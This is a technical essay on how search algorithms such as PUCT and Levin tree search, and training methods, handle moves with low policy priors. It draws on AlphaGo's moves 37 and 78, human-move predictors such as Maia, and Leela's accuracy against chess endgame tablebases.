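The selection rule gives a simple estimate of the wait. An untried move has *n* = 0, so its score is its provisional value plus *cP*√*N*. The favorites' bonuses shrink as their visits accumulate, until their scores are close to their average values. Let Δ be the amount by which the untried move's provisional value falls short of the favorites' average. The search tries the move when its bonus makes up the difference, that is, when *cP*√*N* = Δ, which gives

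$$N \approx \left(\frac{\Delta}{cP}\right)^2$$

With Δ = 0.1 and *c* = 1.5, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.1% after about 4,400 simulations. If the prior is ten times smaller, at 0.01%, it takes a hundred times as many, or about 440,000.

The estimate is too low for a move with a larger prior, because the favorites' bonuses haven't yet shrunk when the search first tries it. In the two-move example, the estimate is 2 visits rather than 14. If the tried moves all look equally good, their remaining bonus is about *c*/√*N*, and adding this to Δ gives a better estimate.

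| Prior | Simple estimate | With the favorites' bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 26 |
| 1% | 44 | 190 |
| 0.1% | 4,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 440,000 | 460,000 |

The search first tries a move that looks exactly as good as the favorites (Δ = 0) after about 1/*P* simulations. The wait grows as 1/*P*² only when the move also looks worse than the favorites. With the settings above, a search of 800 simulations never tries a move whose prior is below about 0.36%.

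All of this assumes that *c* and Δ are constant, but in practice both can change during a search. Leela's developers learned that AlphaZero's *c* grows as the search proceeds when DeepMind published AlphaZero's training pseudocode. They wrote in Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) that their own program, which used a constant *c*, would usually get stuck on one move in very long searches and never switch. They suspected that the constant caused this, and Leela's *c* now grows as well. Δ changes because the favorite's estimated value does. If a deeper search finds a problem with the favorite, Δ falls and the search tries the neglected moves sooner.

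The provisional value of untried moves matters even more, and programs set it differently. Frankston and Howard's version uses 0. If the favorites are worth 0.5, then Δ is 0.5, and the search takes about 110,000 simulations to try a move with a probability of 0.1%. If the favorites are worth −0.3, every untried move looks better than they do, and the search runs through the alternatives quickly. AlphaZero, as Leela's developers read the pseudocode, counts an untried move as lost. In an even position, Δ is then 1, and the search takes 440,000 simulations to try a 0.1% move at *c* = 1.5.

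By default, Leela assigns an untried move the value of the current position minus 0.33, so the wait before search first tries the move is about the same in good and bad positions. Leela also softens the policy with a temperature of 1.36 before using it as a prior. If the only two legal moves have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, this raises the smaller one to 0.62%. With *c* at Leela's starting value of 1.75, the wait falls from about 37,500 simulations to about 1,200, and the growth of *c* shortens it further. The same network output can therefore lead to different waits in different programs.

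### After the first visit

If the network's value estimate for the move is high, the search recovers at once, as it did with B and with Zhou and Riis's queen sacrifice on g8.

If the network misjudges the resulting position, the move's average stays low, and its visits accumulate slowly. Frankston and Howard show that the scores of all the moves converge as the search goes on. Setting them equal to a common score *u*, and dropping the 1 in the denominator, gives each move's share of the visits:

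$$\frac{n(a)}{N} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{P(a)}{u-Q(a)}$$

For a move that appears worse than the favorites by Δ, this means that

$$n(a) \approx \frac{c\,P(a)\sqrt{N}}{\Delta}$$

With the same numbers as before, a 0.1% move has about 15 visits after a million simulations. The search never stops visiting it, but its share of the visits keeps shrinking. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. With equal priors, the search never stops returning to the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits falls as 1/√*N*.

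This slow growth is a problem when a move's strength only becomes visible a few moves later. If a move with a 0.1% prior needs ten visits below it before its value rises, the search has to run for about 440,000 simulations, a hundred times as many as for one visit. Two quiet moves with a prior of 1% each, separated by a forced reply, can also delay the search, although neither prior would be a serious problem alone. The search tries the second move only after about 190 visits to the position where it can be played. All of those visits have to pass through the first move, and it takes about 1.6 million simulations for the first move to get that many. These calculations matter for moves like Miłosz and colleagues' knight sacrifice, which Leela's value estimate badly misjudged.

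Grill and colleagues showed that the same visit shares approximately maximize the average value of the moves minus *c*/√*N* times a KL divergence, with the prior as its first argument. This forward KL gives little weight to moves with small priors, so the search can still move most of its visits to an unlikely move that turns out to be good. For example, suppose a move has a prior of 0.1% and the alternatives are all worth 0, with 800 simulations and *c* = 1.5. If the move's average value is 0.1, the formula gives it 47% of the visits. If its average value is −0.1, the formula gives it 0.03%, which is less than one visit. A low prior therefore hinders the search mainly before it has estimated the move's value.

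Actual visit counts lag behind the formula, though, because they can only grow one at a time. Grill and colleagues note that after a search finds a promising position, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect this.

Frankston and Howard's algorithm instead divides the simulations at each position among the moves in proportion to their priors, regardless of the moves' values. A move with prior *P* then gets its first visit after about 1/*P* simulations, which is 1,000 for a 0.1% move. In a search of 800 simulations, that move has roughly an 80% chance of being tried. A move that turns out to be excellent gets no extra simulations, which Frankston and Howard consider a real loss. But their algorithm can evaluate positions in large batches, and they report that it trained networks of the same quality in about a third of the time on Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello.

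### Rosin's bound

The idea of combining a prior with an upper confidence bound has a theorem behind it, although the theorem is about a simpler problem and a different formula. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, which also appeared as a journal article in 2011, considered a player facing *K* slot machines, or arms. Each arm pays a random amount between 0 and 1 with a fixed average, and the player has *n* pulls. Regret is the amount by which the player's expected winnings fall short of what the best arm would have paid. Without a prior, a standard method called UCB1 keeps the worst-case regret to the order of √(*Kn* log *n*). Rosin gives each arm a weight in advance, with the weights adding up to 1, and proves that his method satisfies

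$$\text{regret} \le \frac{17}{M_*}\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

where *M*\* is the weight of the best arm. The number of arms has dropped out, so the guarantee is good in games with many legal moves, provided the predictor gives the best one a reasonable weight.

The guarantee is almost useless when the best arm has a small weight. Each pull loses at most 1, so regret can't exceed *n*, and the bound is informative only once it falls below *n*. That takes about 11,000 pulls if the best arm has a weight of 50%, and about 6.5 billion if it has 0.1%. Rosin says that the constant 17 is loose, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but they grow slightly faster than 1/*M*\*² as the weight *M*\* shrinks, much like the waiting time under PUCT.

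According to a lemma in the proof, Rosin's method never pulls an arm during *n* pulls if the arm's weight is below *M*/(1.61√*n*), where *M* is the weight of any other arm. If the favorite move has a weight of 70%, for example, a move with a weight below 1.5% is never tried in 800 pulls, even if it is the best move.

His formula differs from PUCT in two ways. It subtracts a penalty from arms with low weights, whereas PUCT multiplies a bonus by the prior, and it values an untried arm at 1, the highest possible payoff. Grill and colleagues call AlphaZero's rule only "loosely inspired" by this kind of work. The bound therefore doesn't carry over to AlphaZero or Leela. Another reason is that the slot machines' averages are fixed, while the value of a chess move changes as the search below it improves.

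Rosin also considers a program that knows the probability that each arm is the best. The weights that minimize the average bound are proportional to the square roots of those probabilities. For two arms with probabilities of 99% and 1%, this gives weights of about 91% and 9%. Taking square roots and rescaling is the same as applying a temperature of 2. Leela's temperature of 1.36 also flattens the policy, though for a different formula. A perfectly calibrated policy may therefore be too narrow to guide a search well, because neglecting the best move does more harm than giving a bad one some extra visits.

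For the same reason, he suggests training the predictor to minimize the average of 1/*M*\* instead of the usual logarithmic penalty. Lowering the best move's weight from 1% to 0.1% increases the logarithmic penalty by 2.3 and 1/*M*\* by 900.

### Levin tree search

A stronger guarantee is available for problems in which the solver makes all the moves. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted a method that L. A. Levin had published in 1973. Their Levin tree search gives each line of moves a cost, which is its length divided by the product of the policy's probabilities along it. The search always expands the cheapest line it hasn't yet expanded, meaning that it adds that line's possible continuations to the tree. If *d* is the length of a solution and π its probability, the number of expansions before the search reaches a solution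 is at most

$$\frac{d}{\pi}$$

for whichever solution makes this smallest.

To prove the bound, let *C* be the solution's cost. When the search reaches the solution, every line it has expanded has a cost of at most *C*, so its length is at most *C* times its probability. The probabilities of the lines that end at the edge of the tree add up to at most 1, so their combined length is at most *C*. The number of expansions can't exceed that combined length, so it is also at most *C*.

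If a solution has five moves with a probability of 30% each, its probability is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, and the bound is 5/0.00243, or about 2,060 expansions. If the probability of any one of these moves falls by a factor of 300, to 0.1%, the bound rises by the same factor, to about 617,000. That is still far lower than the bound without a learned policy, which would be about 263 million with 35 equally likely legal moves at every step.

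These numbers are closely related to solution probability. A program that kept sampling five-move lines from the undamaged policy would need about 410 attempts on average, or about 2,060 moves. Levin tree search guarantees in the worst case what sampling achieves on average. Sampling has an advantage when there are many solutions, because it benefits from their total probability, while Levin's bound uses only the best one. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree with two moves at every step, where half of all lines of a certain length are solutions. If that length is 20, sampling needs about two attempts, but Levin tree search has to expand more than a million positions.

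A search needs to take a line's length into account as well as divide by its probability. Orseau and colleagues prove that a search which always expands the most probable line first may never find a solution, even one with a positive probability, because it can follow an endless sequence of forced moves whose probability never falls.

Two later papers suggest that low probabilities do slow the search, which an upper bound alone doesn't show because the search might usually finish much sooner. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) proves that for any policy and any search that grows its tree outward from the start, some problems take nearly as much work as the upper bound for the paper's own, related method. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) uses a variant of Levin's formula to define the cost of a position, and shows that the number of positions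 up to a given cost is always greater than roughly that cost divided by the average number of continuations. The search has to deal with these positions first.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. When the policy network sampled one line of moves per level, it solved about 65% of them. Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000 in 6.6 million expansions. It used about 2.7 million on 998 of the levels and the rest, more than half the total, on the other two. Orseau and colleagues attribute such cases to the network having solved only the easier levels during training. Giving 1% of the probability to random moves reduced the total to 5.0 million, with slightly more expansions on the easy levels. In the five-move example, with four possible moves at each step, the same 1% would lower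 the damaged policy's bound from 617,000 to 178,000 and raise the other policy's bound by less than 1%.

The bound doesn't apply directly to chess or Go, because a winning move there has to work against every reply the opponent could choose, whereas a single-agent problem is solved by one successful line. It comes closest to applying in puzzles where every reply is forced. It gives no guarantee for ordinary positions, though I still expect one very improbable move in a line to account for most of the search needed to find it.

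### Learning to play a neglected move

Training can remove the problem instead of working around it, but a low probability slows down some kinds of training as well. The slowest is the kind that learns directly from results. A policy-gradient method lets the policy sample a move, compares the result with what the program expected, and adjusts the scores that go into the softmax. The difference between the result and the expectation is the move's advantage, *A*. Averaged over the moves that the policy might sample, the change in the score of move *a* is

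$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,p(a)\,A(a)$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The factor *p(a)* is there because a move usually has to be sampled before its result can count. A move with a probability of 0.1% comes up once in 1,000 tries on average, and there is a 37% chance that it won't come up at all in 1,000 tries.

Even when the policy does sample a strong move, one success raises the move's probability only slightly. Suppose a strong move always earns 1, the only other move always earns 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the strong move starts at 0.1%, sampling it once raises its probability to about 0.12%, and it still takes more than 800 tries on average to sample it again. The following table shows how many average updates the strong move needs to reach 50%.

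| Starting probability | Updates to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66 |
| 1% | 540 |
| 0.1% | 5,100 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 |

The number of updates is roughly proportional to 1/*p*, so it grows more slowly as *p* falls than the number of simulations in PUCT, which grows roughly as 1/*p*². But each update requires a sampled move and its result, which may mean playing a whole game, while a simulation usually needs only one network evaluation.

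With more than two moves, the probability of the best move can fall even while its score is rising. Suppose a good move earns 0.9 and has a probability of 80%, the best move earns 1 and has 0.1%, and a bad move earns 0 and has the rest. The expected result is 0.721, so the good and best moves both have positive advantages. But the good move is sampled so much more often that its score rises about 500 times faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next update on average takes away nearly 1% of the best move's probability, lowering it from 0.1% to about 0.099%. That probability doesn't begin to recover until the bad move is almost gone, and by then the only difference left to learn from is the 0.1 between the good and best moves.

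These calculations assume each position has its own set of scores. A real network shares its weights among all positions, so it may learn about a sacrifice from similar sacrifices in other positions. This sharing can also lower the move's probability if most moves that look like it are bad.

Training, like search, can depend on the value estimate. When Miłosz and colleagues retrained Leela's policy through self-play, they calculated each move's advantage from the network's value estimates before and after the move, without waiting for the game to end. If the estimate is lower after a winning sacrifice than after the alternatives, sampling the sacrifice makes the policy less likely to play it again, until the value estimate improves.

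After retraining, the policy of Miłosz and colleagues solved some puzzles that the original network had missed by ranking the winning move second or third, but they found no recovery where that network had given the winning move less than about 5% probability. This is good evidence that such moves are hard to recover in practice, but not that 5% is a general threshold, because training lasted only about two thousand steps and included a penalty for departing from the original policy. The penalty preserves moves to which the original policy gave substantial probability, but they acknowledge that it can't help discover strong moves that the original had practically ruled out.

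A policy learns a move much faster from a search than from a policy gradient, provided that the search has found the move. When the policy is trained to match the search's visit shares, each update changes a move's score in proportion to its visit share minus its current probability. If a move has a probability of 0.1% and gets 60% of the visits, that difference is 0.599. With a policy gradient, an advantage of 0.9 would change the score in proportion to only 0.0009 on average.

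If the search never visits the move, its target is zero, and the update lowers its probability further. Grill and colleagues point out that visit counts improve the target only for moves the search has tried at least once, which is a problem for moves that only a very large search would try. When the probability is already small, each update lowers it only slightly, but nothing in the target raises it again. AlphaZero's random noise at the start of each search is meant to counter this by occasionally causing the search to visit such a move.

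## Policies trained on human games, and AlphaGo's moves 37 and 78

Researchers trained programs on records of human games long before programs could learn from their own searches. These records contain millions of positions, each with the move a person chose. A policy that gives this move a high probability has predicted the person's choice correctly, but the move may not be strong.

### Predicting moves in Go

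The early Go predictors relied on small patterns of stones. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006), in *Bayesian pattern ranking for move prediction in the game of Go*, collected the patterns around the moves of 181,000 expert games and learned which ones experts tend to play. Their program's first choice matched the expert's move in 34% of test positions. Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo ratings of move patterns in the game of Go*, reached 34.9% with only 652 training games. He treated each move as a team of features, such as its pattern and whether it captures stones, and multiplied the features' strengths to get the team's strength. A move's probability is its team's strength divided by the total for all legal moves.

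Both papers also plotted rank curves, which show how often the expert's move was among the program's first *n* choices. Coulom reported an average log-probability of −2.69 for the expert's move, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 6.8%. According to Silver and colleagues, the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo used predictions of expert moves to narrow their search to the most probable candidates, so the search could exclude a strong move with an unusual pattern.

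AlphaGo's human-trained policy, a deep network, predicted 57.0% of the moves in a test set of a million positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. The positions came from games between amateurs ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top grades on the KGS server. AlphaGo also had a pattern-based policy for rollouts, which are quick games played to the end from a position to estimate its value. That policy predicted the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds.

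Small differences in accuracy went with large differences in strength. When the networks played their own moves without search, one with 54.6% accuracy won 36% of its games against the network that AlphaGo used in matches, which had 55.4% accuracy. A larger network with 55.9% accuracy won 67% of its games against the same opponent. Averaging the larger network's output over eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy to 57.0% and its win rate to 69%. But each evaluation then took 55 milliseconds instead of about 7, and with search the same network won only 5% of its games.

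The policy network still made AlphaGo much stronger. When Silver and colleagues replaced its priors with probabilities from small patterns, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2890 to 2077.

### Predicting moves in chess

In chess, researchers have usually trained policies on human games to imitate players of a given rating. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the Maia-3 family of networks in *Chessformer* and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from blitz (fast) games on Lichess. They measured accuracy as the share of positions in which the model's first choice matched the player's move.

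| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie, policy alone | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |

*Matilda* (2026), which builds on Maia-3, calls that model the most accurate predictor of human chess moves so far. Maia-3 is only a few percentage points ahead of much older work, and no model can get close to 100% accuracy, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position.

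The test set leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can memorize, and everything after a player's clock has dropped below 30 seconds. Such choices affect the score as much as the model does. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) reports 55.23% for a smaller network on 1.1 million positions from slower games, with the openings included. His figures for each phase of the game imply that leaving out the first 15 moves by each side would have raised this to 57.4%. His claim to have beaten Maia-2 is weakened by his use of that model's published score from a different test set.

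In Otter's other results, the player's move was among the network's first five choices 90.95% of the time. Given only the board and the players' ratings, a version of the network predicted 47.6% of the moves. Adding the last 20 moves of the game raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock and time control raised it to 55.2%. The strongest move on the board doesn't depend on how many seconds the player has left, so the last gain comes from modeling how people behave, including when they are likely to choose a worse move.

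### Why the weaker policy guided the search better

AlphaGo's reward-trained policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained policy but was worse at guiding the search. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because the reward-trained policy concentrates on a single move, whereas people spread their choices over several promising ones.

The setup of the match between the two policies supports this. Both policies sampled their moves, and a policy that samples gets stronger simply by becoming narrower, because it draws fewer bad moves. (For one Leela policy, the gap between sampling and playing the top move was about 900 rating points.) Some of the 80% could come from narrowing alone, without any improvement in how the policy ranks the moves. Narrowing has no such benefit in a search, which can reject a bad move after examining it but is slow to reach a strong move with a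 very low prior.

The search worked better with a value network trained on the reward-trained policy's games than with one trained on the human-trained policy's games, which fits the same account. If a policy makes fewer random mistakes, the results of its games are a better guide to who was winning. The same narrowness could therefore make a policy both a worse prior and a better source of training games.

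Self-play does not necessarily narrow a policy. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) tested a Leela network trained on visit counts from self-play alongside three models trained on human games. On one set of blitz positions, they measured how often each model's top move matched the player's move and the average probability the model gave to the player's move.

| Model | Training games | Top move matches | Average probability | Ratio |
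|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (BT4) | self-play | 41.3% | 30.6% | 0.74 |
| Maia | human | 50.4% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| Maia-2 | human | 52.3% | 41.0% | 0.78 |
| Allie | human | 56.4% | 44.1% | 0.78 |

If a policy always put all its probability on one move, the two percentages would be equal and the ratio would be 1. Leela's ratio is slightly lower than the others, so it shows no sign of concentrating more on its favorite move than the human-trained models do. This index is crude and would change with the temperature, but it suggests that the reward target, rather than self-play itself, narrowed AlphaGo's second policy. The Leela policy that Miłosz and colleagues retrained suggests the same, because it gave some puzzle solutions almost no probability after learning from advantages.

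The word "promising" in the explanation has less support. In Otter's results, the weakest players' moves were the hardest to predict. The network's top five choices included 86% of the moves played by people rated below 1100 and 93% of the moves played by people rated 1900 to 1999. At least some of the variety in human play probably comes from mistakes. Strong Go amateurs presumably differ more often over which good move to play, but Silver and colleagues didn't measure how much probability the human-trained policy gave to good moves.

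A direct test would raise the reward-trained policy's temperature until its average entropy matched the human-trained policy's, then use each as the prior in the same search. If the difference disappeared, narrowness would have been the cause. If it remained, the human-trained policy must also rank moves in a way that suits the search better. This could be because the search tries odd moves and so reaches many positions that never arise when a strong policy plays itself. Without that experiment, narrowness is the more likely explanation but isn't established.

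### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in a match in Seoul (Hassabis, 2016, in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*). AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's and unusually far from the edge. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply.

The famous 1 in 10,000 figure comes from a post that Google, DeepMind's owner, published after the match. The post says this was the chance, according to the company's data, of the move being played "by a human". A later web page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, repeats the figure but describes it only as the chance of the move "being used". Leaving out "by a human" makes it sound as if AlphaGo had been 99.99% certain to play something else.

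Google's post doesn't identify the network behind the 0.01% figure, but it was almost certainly the human-trained policy, since that was AlphaGo's most accurate predictor of human moves and also provided the prior for the search. So the figure estimates how often players like those on KGS would choose the move, not how strong it is. It also needs some caution because Silver and colleagues published the policy's accuracy but not its calibration, and very small probabilities are the hardest to check.

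Moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can also be fairly common, because a Go position can have many of them. If 200 of the legal moves have a probability of 0.01% each, their total is 2%, and a person will play one of them about once in 50 moves, or several times in an ordinary game. Most of these would be mistakes. Move 37 stood out because it was so unlikely and still looked good to strong players afterwards.

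The move's low prior made the search try it later but didn't prevent the search from choosing it. The version that played Fan Hui five months before the Lee match used a *c* of 5, which gives the prior more weight than in the previous section's examples, though the settings for the Lee match may have differed. With a *c* of 5, the search first tries an untried move with a prior of 0.01% after about 10,000 simulations if the move looks as good as the favorites, and after about 58,000 if it looks worse by 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1. AlphaGo's rollouts ran at roughly 1,000 per second on each processor thread, and the single-machine version had 48 processors, so the delay probably lasted only seconds.

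How soon the search reaches the move also depends on a temperature setting of 0.67, which AlphaGo applied to the policy's output before using it as the prior. The paper's notation suggests that the program raised each probability to the power 0.67. That would turn 0.01% into about 0.2% before rescaling, and the search would reach the move much sooner. If the program instead divided the scores by 0.67, as in the usual softmax formula, the result would be about 0.0001%, and the search would take far longer to reach the move.

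After the first visit, the search depends mainly on the move's estimated value, which AlphaGo computed as an equal mixture of the value network's estimate and the rollout results. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, an outsider's reading of the AlphaGo paper, argues that the move "must have had a very high action value" to overcome its prior. But a small advantage is enough in a long search. Suppose all the alternatives are worth 0, untried moves also start at 0, and the search runs for 100,000 simulations. A move with a prior of 0.01% then gets half the visits if its value is only about 0.03, a lead of 1.6 percentage points in winning chances.

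Another rule helped moves that the search discovered late. AlphaGo played the most-visited move, but it extended the search if a different move had the highest average value. This matters for a strong move with a low prior, which can lead in value before it leads in visits.

Bailey also argues that the value network must have supplied the high value, because the rollout policy had learned only from human games. This doesn't follow, because a rollout policy that would never choose move 37 can still win most of the games that continue from it. Determining whether the high value came from the value network or the rollouts would require the program's own numbers from that position.

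### Move 78

Lee played White in the fourth game, and with move 78 he wedged a stone between two black ones. Google's post gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played". AlphaGo's next moves were poor, and Lee won the game.

AlphaGo's developers have given two kinds of explanation for the loss. During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. He said the value network put its winning chances at about 70% at that point, and the estimate only collapsed around move 87. According to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), the team looked for bugs after the game and found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the developers, told the outlet, "The bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous move." The article calls the wedge Lee's 78th move of the match, but it was his 39th move of that game, because the numbering counts both players'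 moves.

The wedge's low prior probability, 0.01%, can explain only part of the loss. AlphaGo's search applied the same rule to its opponent's replies as to its own moves. While choosing move 77, the program would have needed at least about 10,000 simulations through the resulting position before it first tried the wedge, so it may have chosen move 77 after searching the wedge little or not at all. Once the wedge was played, its prior no longer mattered. The search began again from the new position and still chose a bad answer.

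That second failure must have come from the networks' outputs for positions after the wedge. Hassabis's account points to the value estimate, which stayed high for about eight moves too long. A very low prior on one of White's later moves could have had the same effect by keeping the search away from the line that refuted AlphaGo's reply. The developers' statements don't give the priors for those moves, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

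The result also does not show that the wedge was sound, since Lee could have won with a move that had a good answer if AlphaGo missed it. A current Go engine could test this by searching the position before the wedge and after Black's best reply. Google, IT Brew and Google DeepMind's page report no such analysis, though the Google DeepMind page calls the move "inventive". The move was certainly very effective against that version of AlphaGo, but these accounts leave open whether it was strong in the sense of keeping the best achievable result.

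Lee was also far stronger than the amateurs whose games trained the policy, so his chance of playing the wedge may have been far higher than 1 in 10,000. Individual habits matter too, even among players of similar strength. *Matilda* reports that earlier researchers improved predictions by 4–5 percentage points by training a chess model further on one person's games, though this took at least 5,000 games per person. KataGo, an open-source Go program, now has a network for imitating people that takes the player's strength and the era into account, so it can give the same move a different probability for a professional than for an amateur.

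### Human moves as a test of coverage

A human record can sometimes prove that a policy's coverage is good. If the recorded move *h* is strong, the total probability on strong moves is at least the probability of that move:

$$M(s) \ge p(h \mid s)$$

A policy that gives 60% to a winning move by a grandmaster therefore has a coverage of at least 60% in that position. A policy that gives the grandmaster's move very little probability may still have high coverage, because it may put most of its probability on other winning moves. If the recorded move is a mistake, its probability only sets an upper limit on coverage, since at most the remaining probability can be on strong moves.

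This is why the accuracy figures can't be used to rank policies by coverage. In Siu and Istead's test, Leela's top move matched the human move 41% of the time and Allie's 56%, although Leela's network learned from a much stronger player than the people in the test. Perplexity, which *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) uses alongside accuracy to evaluate predictions of individual players' moves, has the same limitation because it also depends on which moves people played. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities given to those moves, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a geometric mean of 12.5%.

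Kumar S says that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders because it learns the most common move at each rating. He gives no numbers, and his explanation applies only to the network's top choice. The training target still favors giving 5% to a blunder that 5% of players make, even though the network should never rank it first. He also cites the higher top-five accuracy as a sign of better calibration, but top-five accuracy depends only on the order of the moves. Only a calibration test could show whether Otter's probabilities for blunders are too low.

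The more serious gap is in strong moves that people rarely play. A perfectly calibrated model of human play gives such a move a very low probability, which improves the model's score on the usual tests. Before 2016, a policy that gave move 37 a probability of 30% would have scored worse on human games than one that gave it 0.01%.

An engine can correct a human-trained policy's preferences only among the moves it is given to evaluate. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) built models of eight elite chess players and had them play each other. To keep the play strong enough, he took each model's five most probable moves and used Stockfish to reduce the probabilities of the worse ones. A move that is a pawn worse than the best of the five has its probability divided by about 7 before rescaling. Stockfish never evaluates a move that the model ranks sixth or lower, however strong it is.

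Human games are more useful for supplying positions than for showing which moves are strong. They contain positions that people actually reach, including awkward ones that follow a mistake. If an engine or an exact solution identifies the strong moves, researchers can measure how much probability a policy gives to all of them, whichever move the player chose. With an exact solution, a move can count as correct even if no person has ever played it.

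## Tests against games and endgames with known answers

A few simple games and the last stages of chess have exact solutions. Researchers can therefore list every strong move in a position without relying on an engine's evaluation or a person's choice, which makes these positions the most reliable test of a policy.

In chess, the solutions come from endgame tablebases. The program that builds one starts from the checkmates and works backwards. It labels a position a win for the side to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Positions that still have no label at the end are draws. Complete tablebases now reach seven pieces, including the kings, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Even with few pieces on the board, amateurs often make mistakes, and the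 best players in the world sometimes do too, according to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016).

### Leela against the tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nearly 21 million positions with three or four pieces. They covered all the nontrivial endgames of that size and kept only positions in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

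They compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received 60 updates since starting from random play, and the strong one was the best available in May 2021. Each network played its top move, first without search and then after 400 simulations. The table gives the share of positions with a mistake, except in the last column, which gives the number of mistakes.

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Weak policy | Weak, with search | Strong policy | Strong, with search |
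|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 8.5% | 0.62% | 0.15% | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 8.9% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 7.3% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 10.0% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 10.4% | 1.09% | 0.14% | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 11.7% | 1.10% | 0.24% | 196 |
| All, with three-piece endgames | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.23% | 714 |

Without search, the strong policy made a mistake about once in 435 positions, and adding search removed more than 98% of those mistakes. In every endgame except queen against rook, the strong policy alone did better than the weak network with 400 search simulations, so training mattered more than search.

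Even the weak network, which had barely started training, was right in 90% of the positions, so many of them must have several correct moves. The average over all positions therefore doesn't show how policies do in the harder groups. In queen against rook, for example, the strong policy made mistakes in 0.15% of the won positions but 2% of the drawn ones, where the defender often has few moves that hold the draw.

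Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by depth, which for a win is the number of moves to checkmate under best play. With 400 simulations, mistakes remained only at greater depths. The policy alone made more mistakes at depths with few positions, possibly because the network had seen fewer such positions in training. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, and positions at rare depths may also be more difficult.

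These results measure top-move play, so they don't show how much probability the winning moves received when the top move was wrong. Haque and colleagues give that information for only four positions. The table compares a winning move with a drawing move in each position. The values are the network's estimates after each move, on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Winning move | Prior | Value | Drawing move | Prior | Value | Result of the search |
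|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to g1 | 9.7% | 0.35 | Queen to a1 | 10.7% | 0.01 | Right after a few simulations |
| King to d3 | 28.4% | 0.85 | King to c3 | 32.3% | 0.91 | Wrong until about 12,000 simulations |
| King to b5 | 7.3% | 0.271 | King to d6 | 7.0% | 0.283 | Wrong at first, then right |
| Pawn to d4 | 35.6% | 0.105 | King to b3 | 34.8% | 0.146 | Wrong until about 2,700 simulations |

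All four cases are close. In the position where king to d3 wins, king to d5 also wins and has a prior of 27.8%, so the policy gives winning moves 56% in total. Sampling a move from the policy would therefore keep the win more often than not, although its top move would lose it.

The search went wrong mainly because of the value estimates. In the three positions where it failed for a while, the network rated the drawing move higher than the winning one, though in two of them the policy gave the winning move the highest probability. The search recovered once it was deep enough for better estimates later in the tree to outweigh the initial one. These examples therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a winning move has a prior of 0.1%, and four hand-picked cases can't show how often that happens.

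A master's thesis of the same title, Haque (2021), extended the tests to five pieces. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, then tested newer versions of both programs without search, using a 1% sample for the endgames with five pieces. Leela's top move was a mistake in 1.32% of the winning positions and 1.07% of the drawing ones, and Stockfish's was a mistake in 1.47% and 1.67%. (Stockfish's network evaluates positions and doesn't give probabilities to moves, and Sadmine and colleagues don't explain how they got a move from it without search.)

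Leela had higher error rates than in the earlier study. In queen against queen, for example, its error rate was 0.96%, compared with 0.15% before. This doesn't mean that Leela had become worse, because Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of about 2850 to compare them fairly, and the two studies selected their positions differently.

Leela's most surprising mistakes are in positions that look easy. When White has a queen and a bishop against a single pawn and is already attacking the pawn, the reported figures imply that Leela's top move gave up the win about 0.9% of the time. With a bishop and a knight against a pawn, where winning requires much more precise play, it gave up 3.4% of the wins. All of these rates are for networks from 2023 or earlier, so they don't measure how current ones perform.

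### Nim

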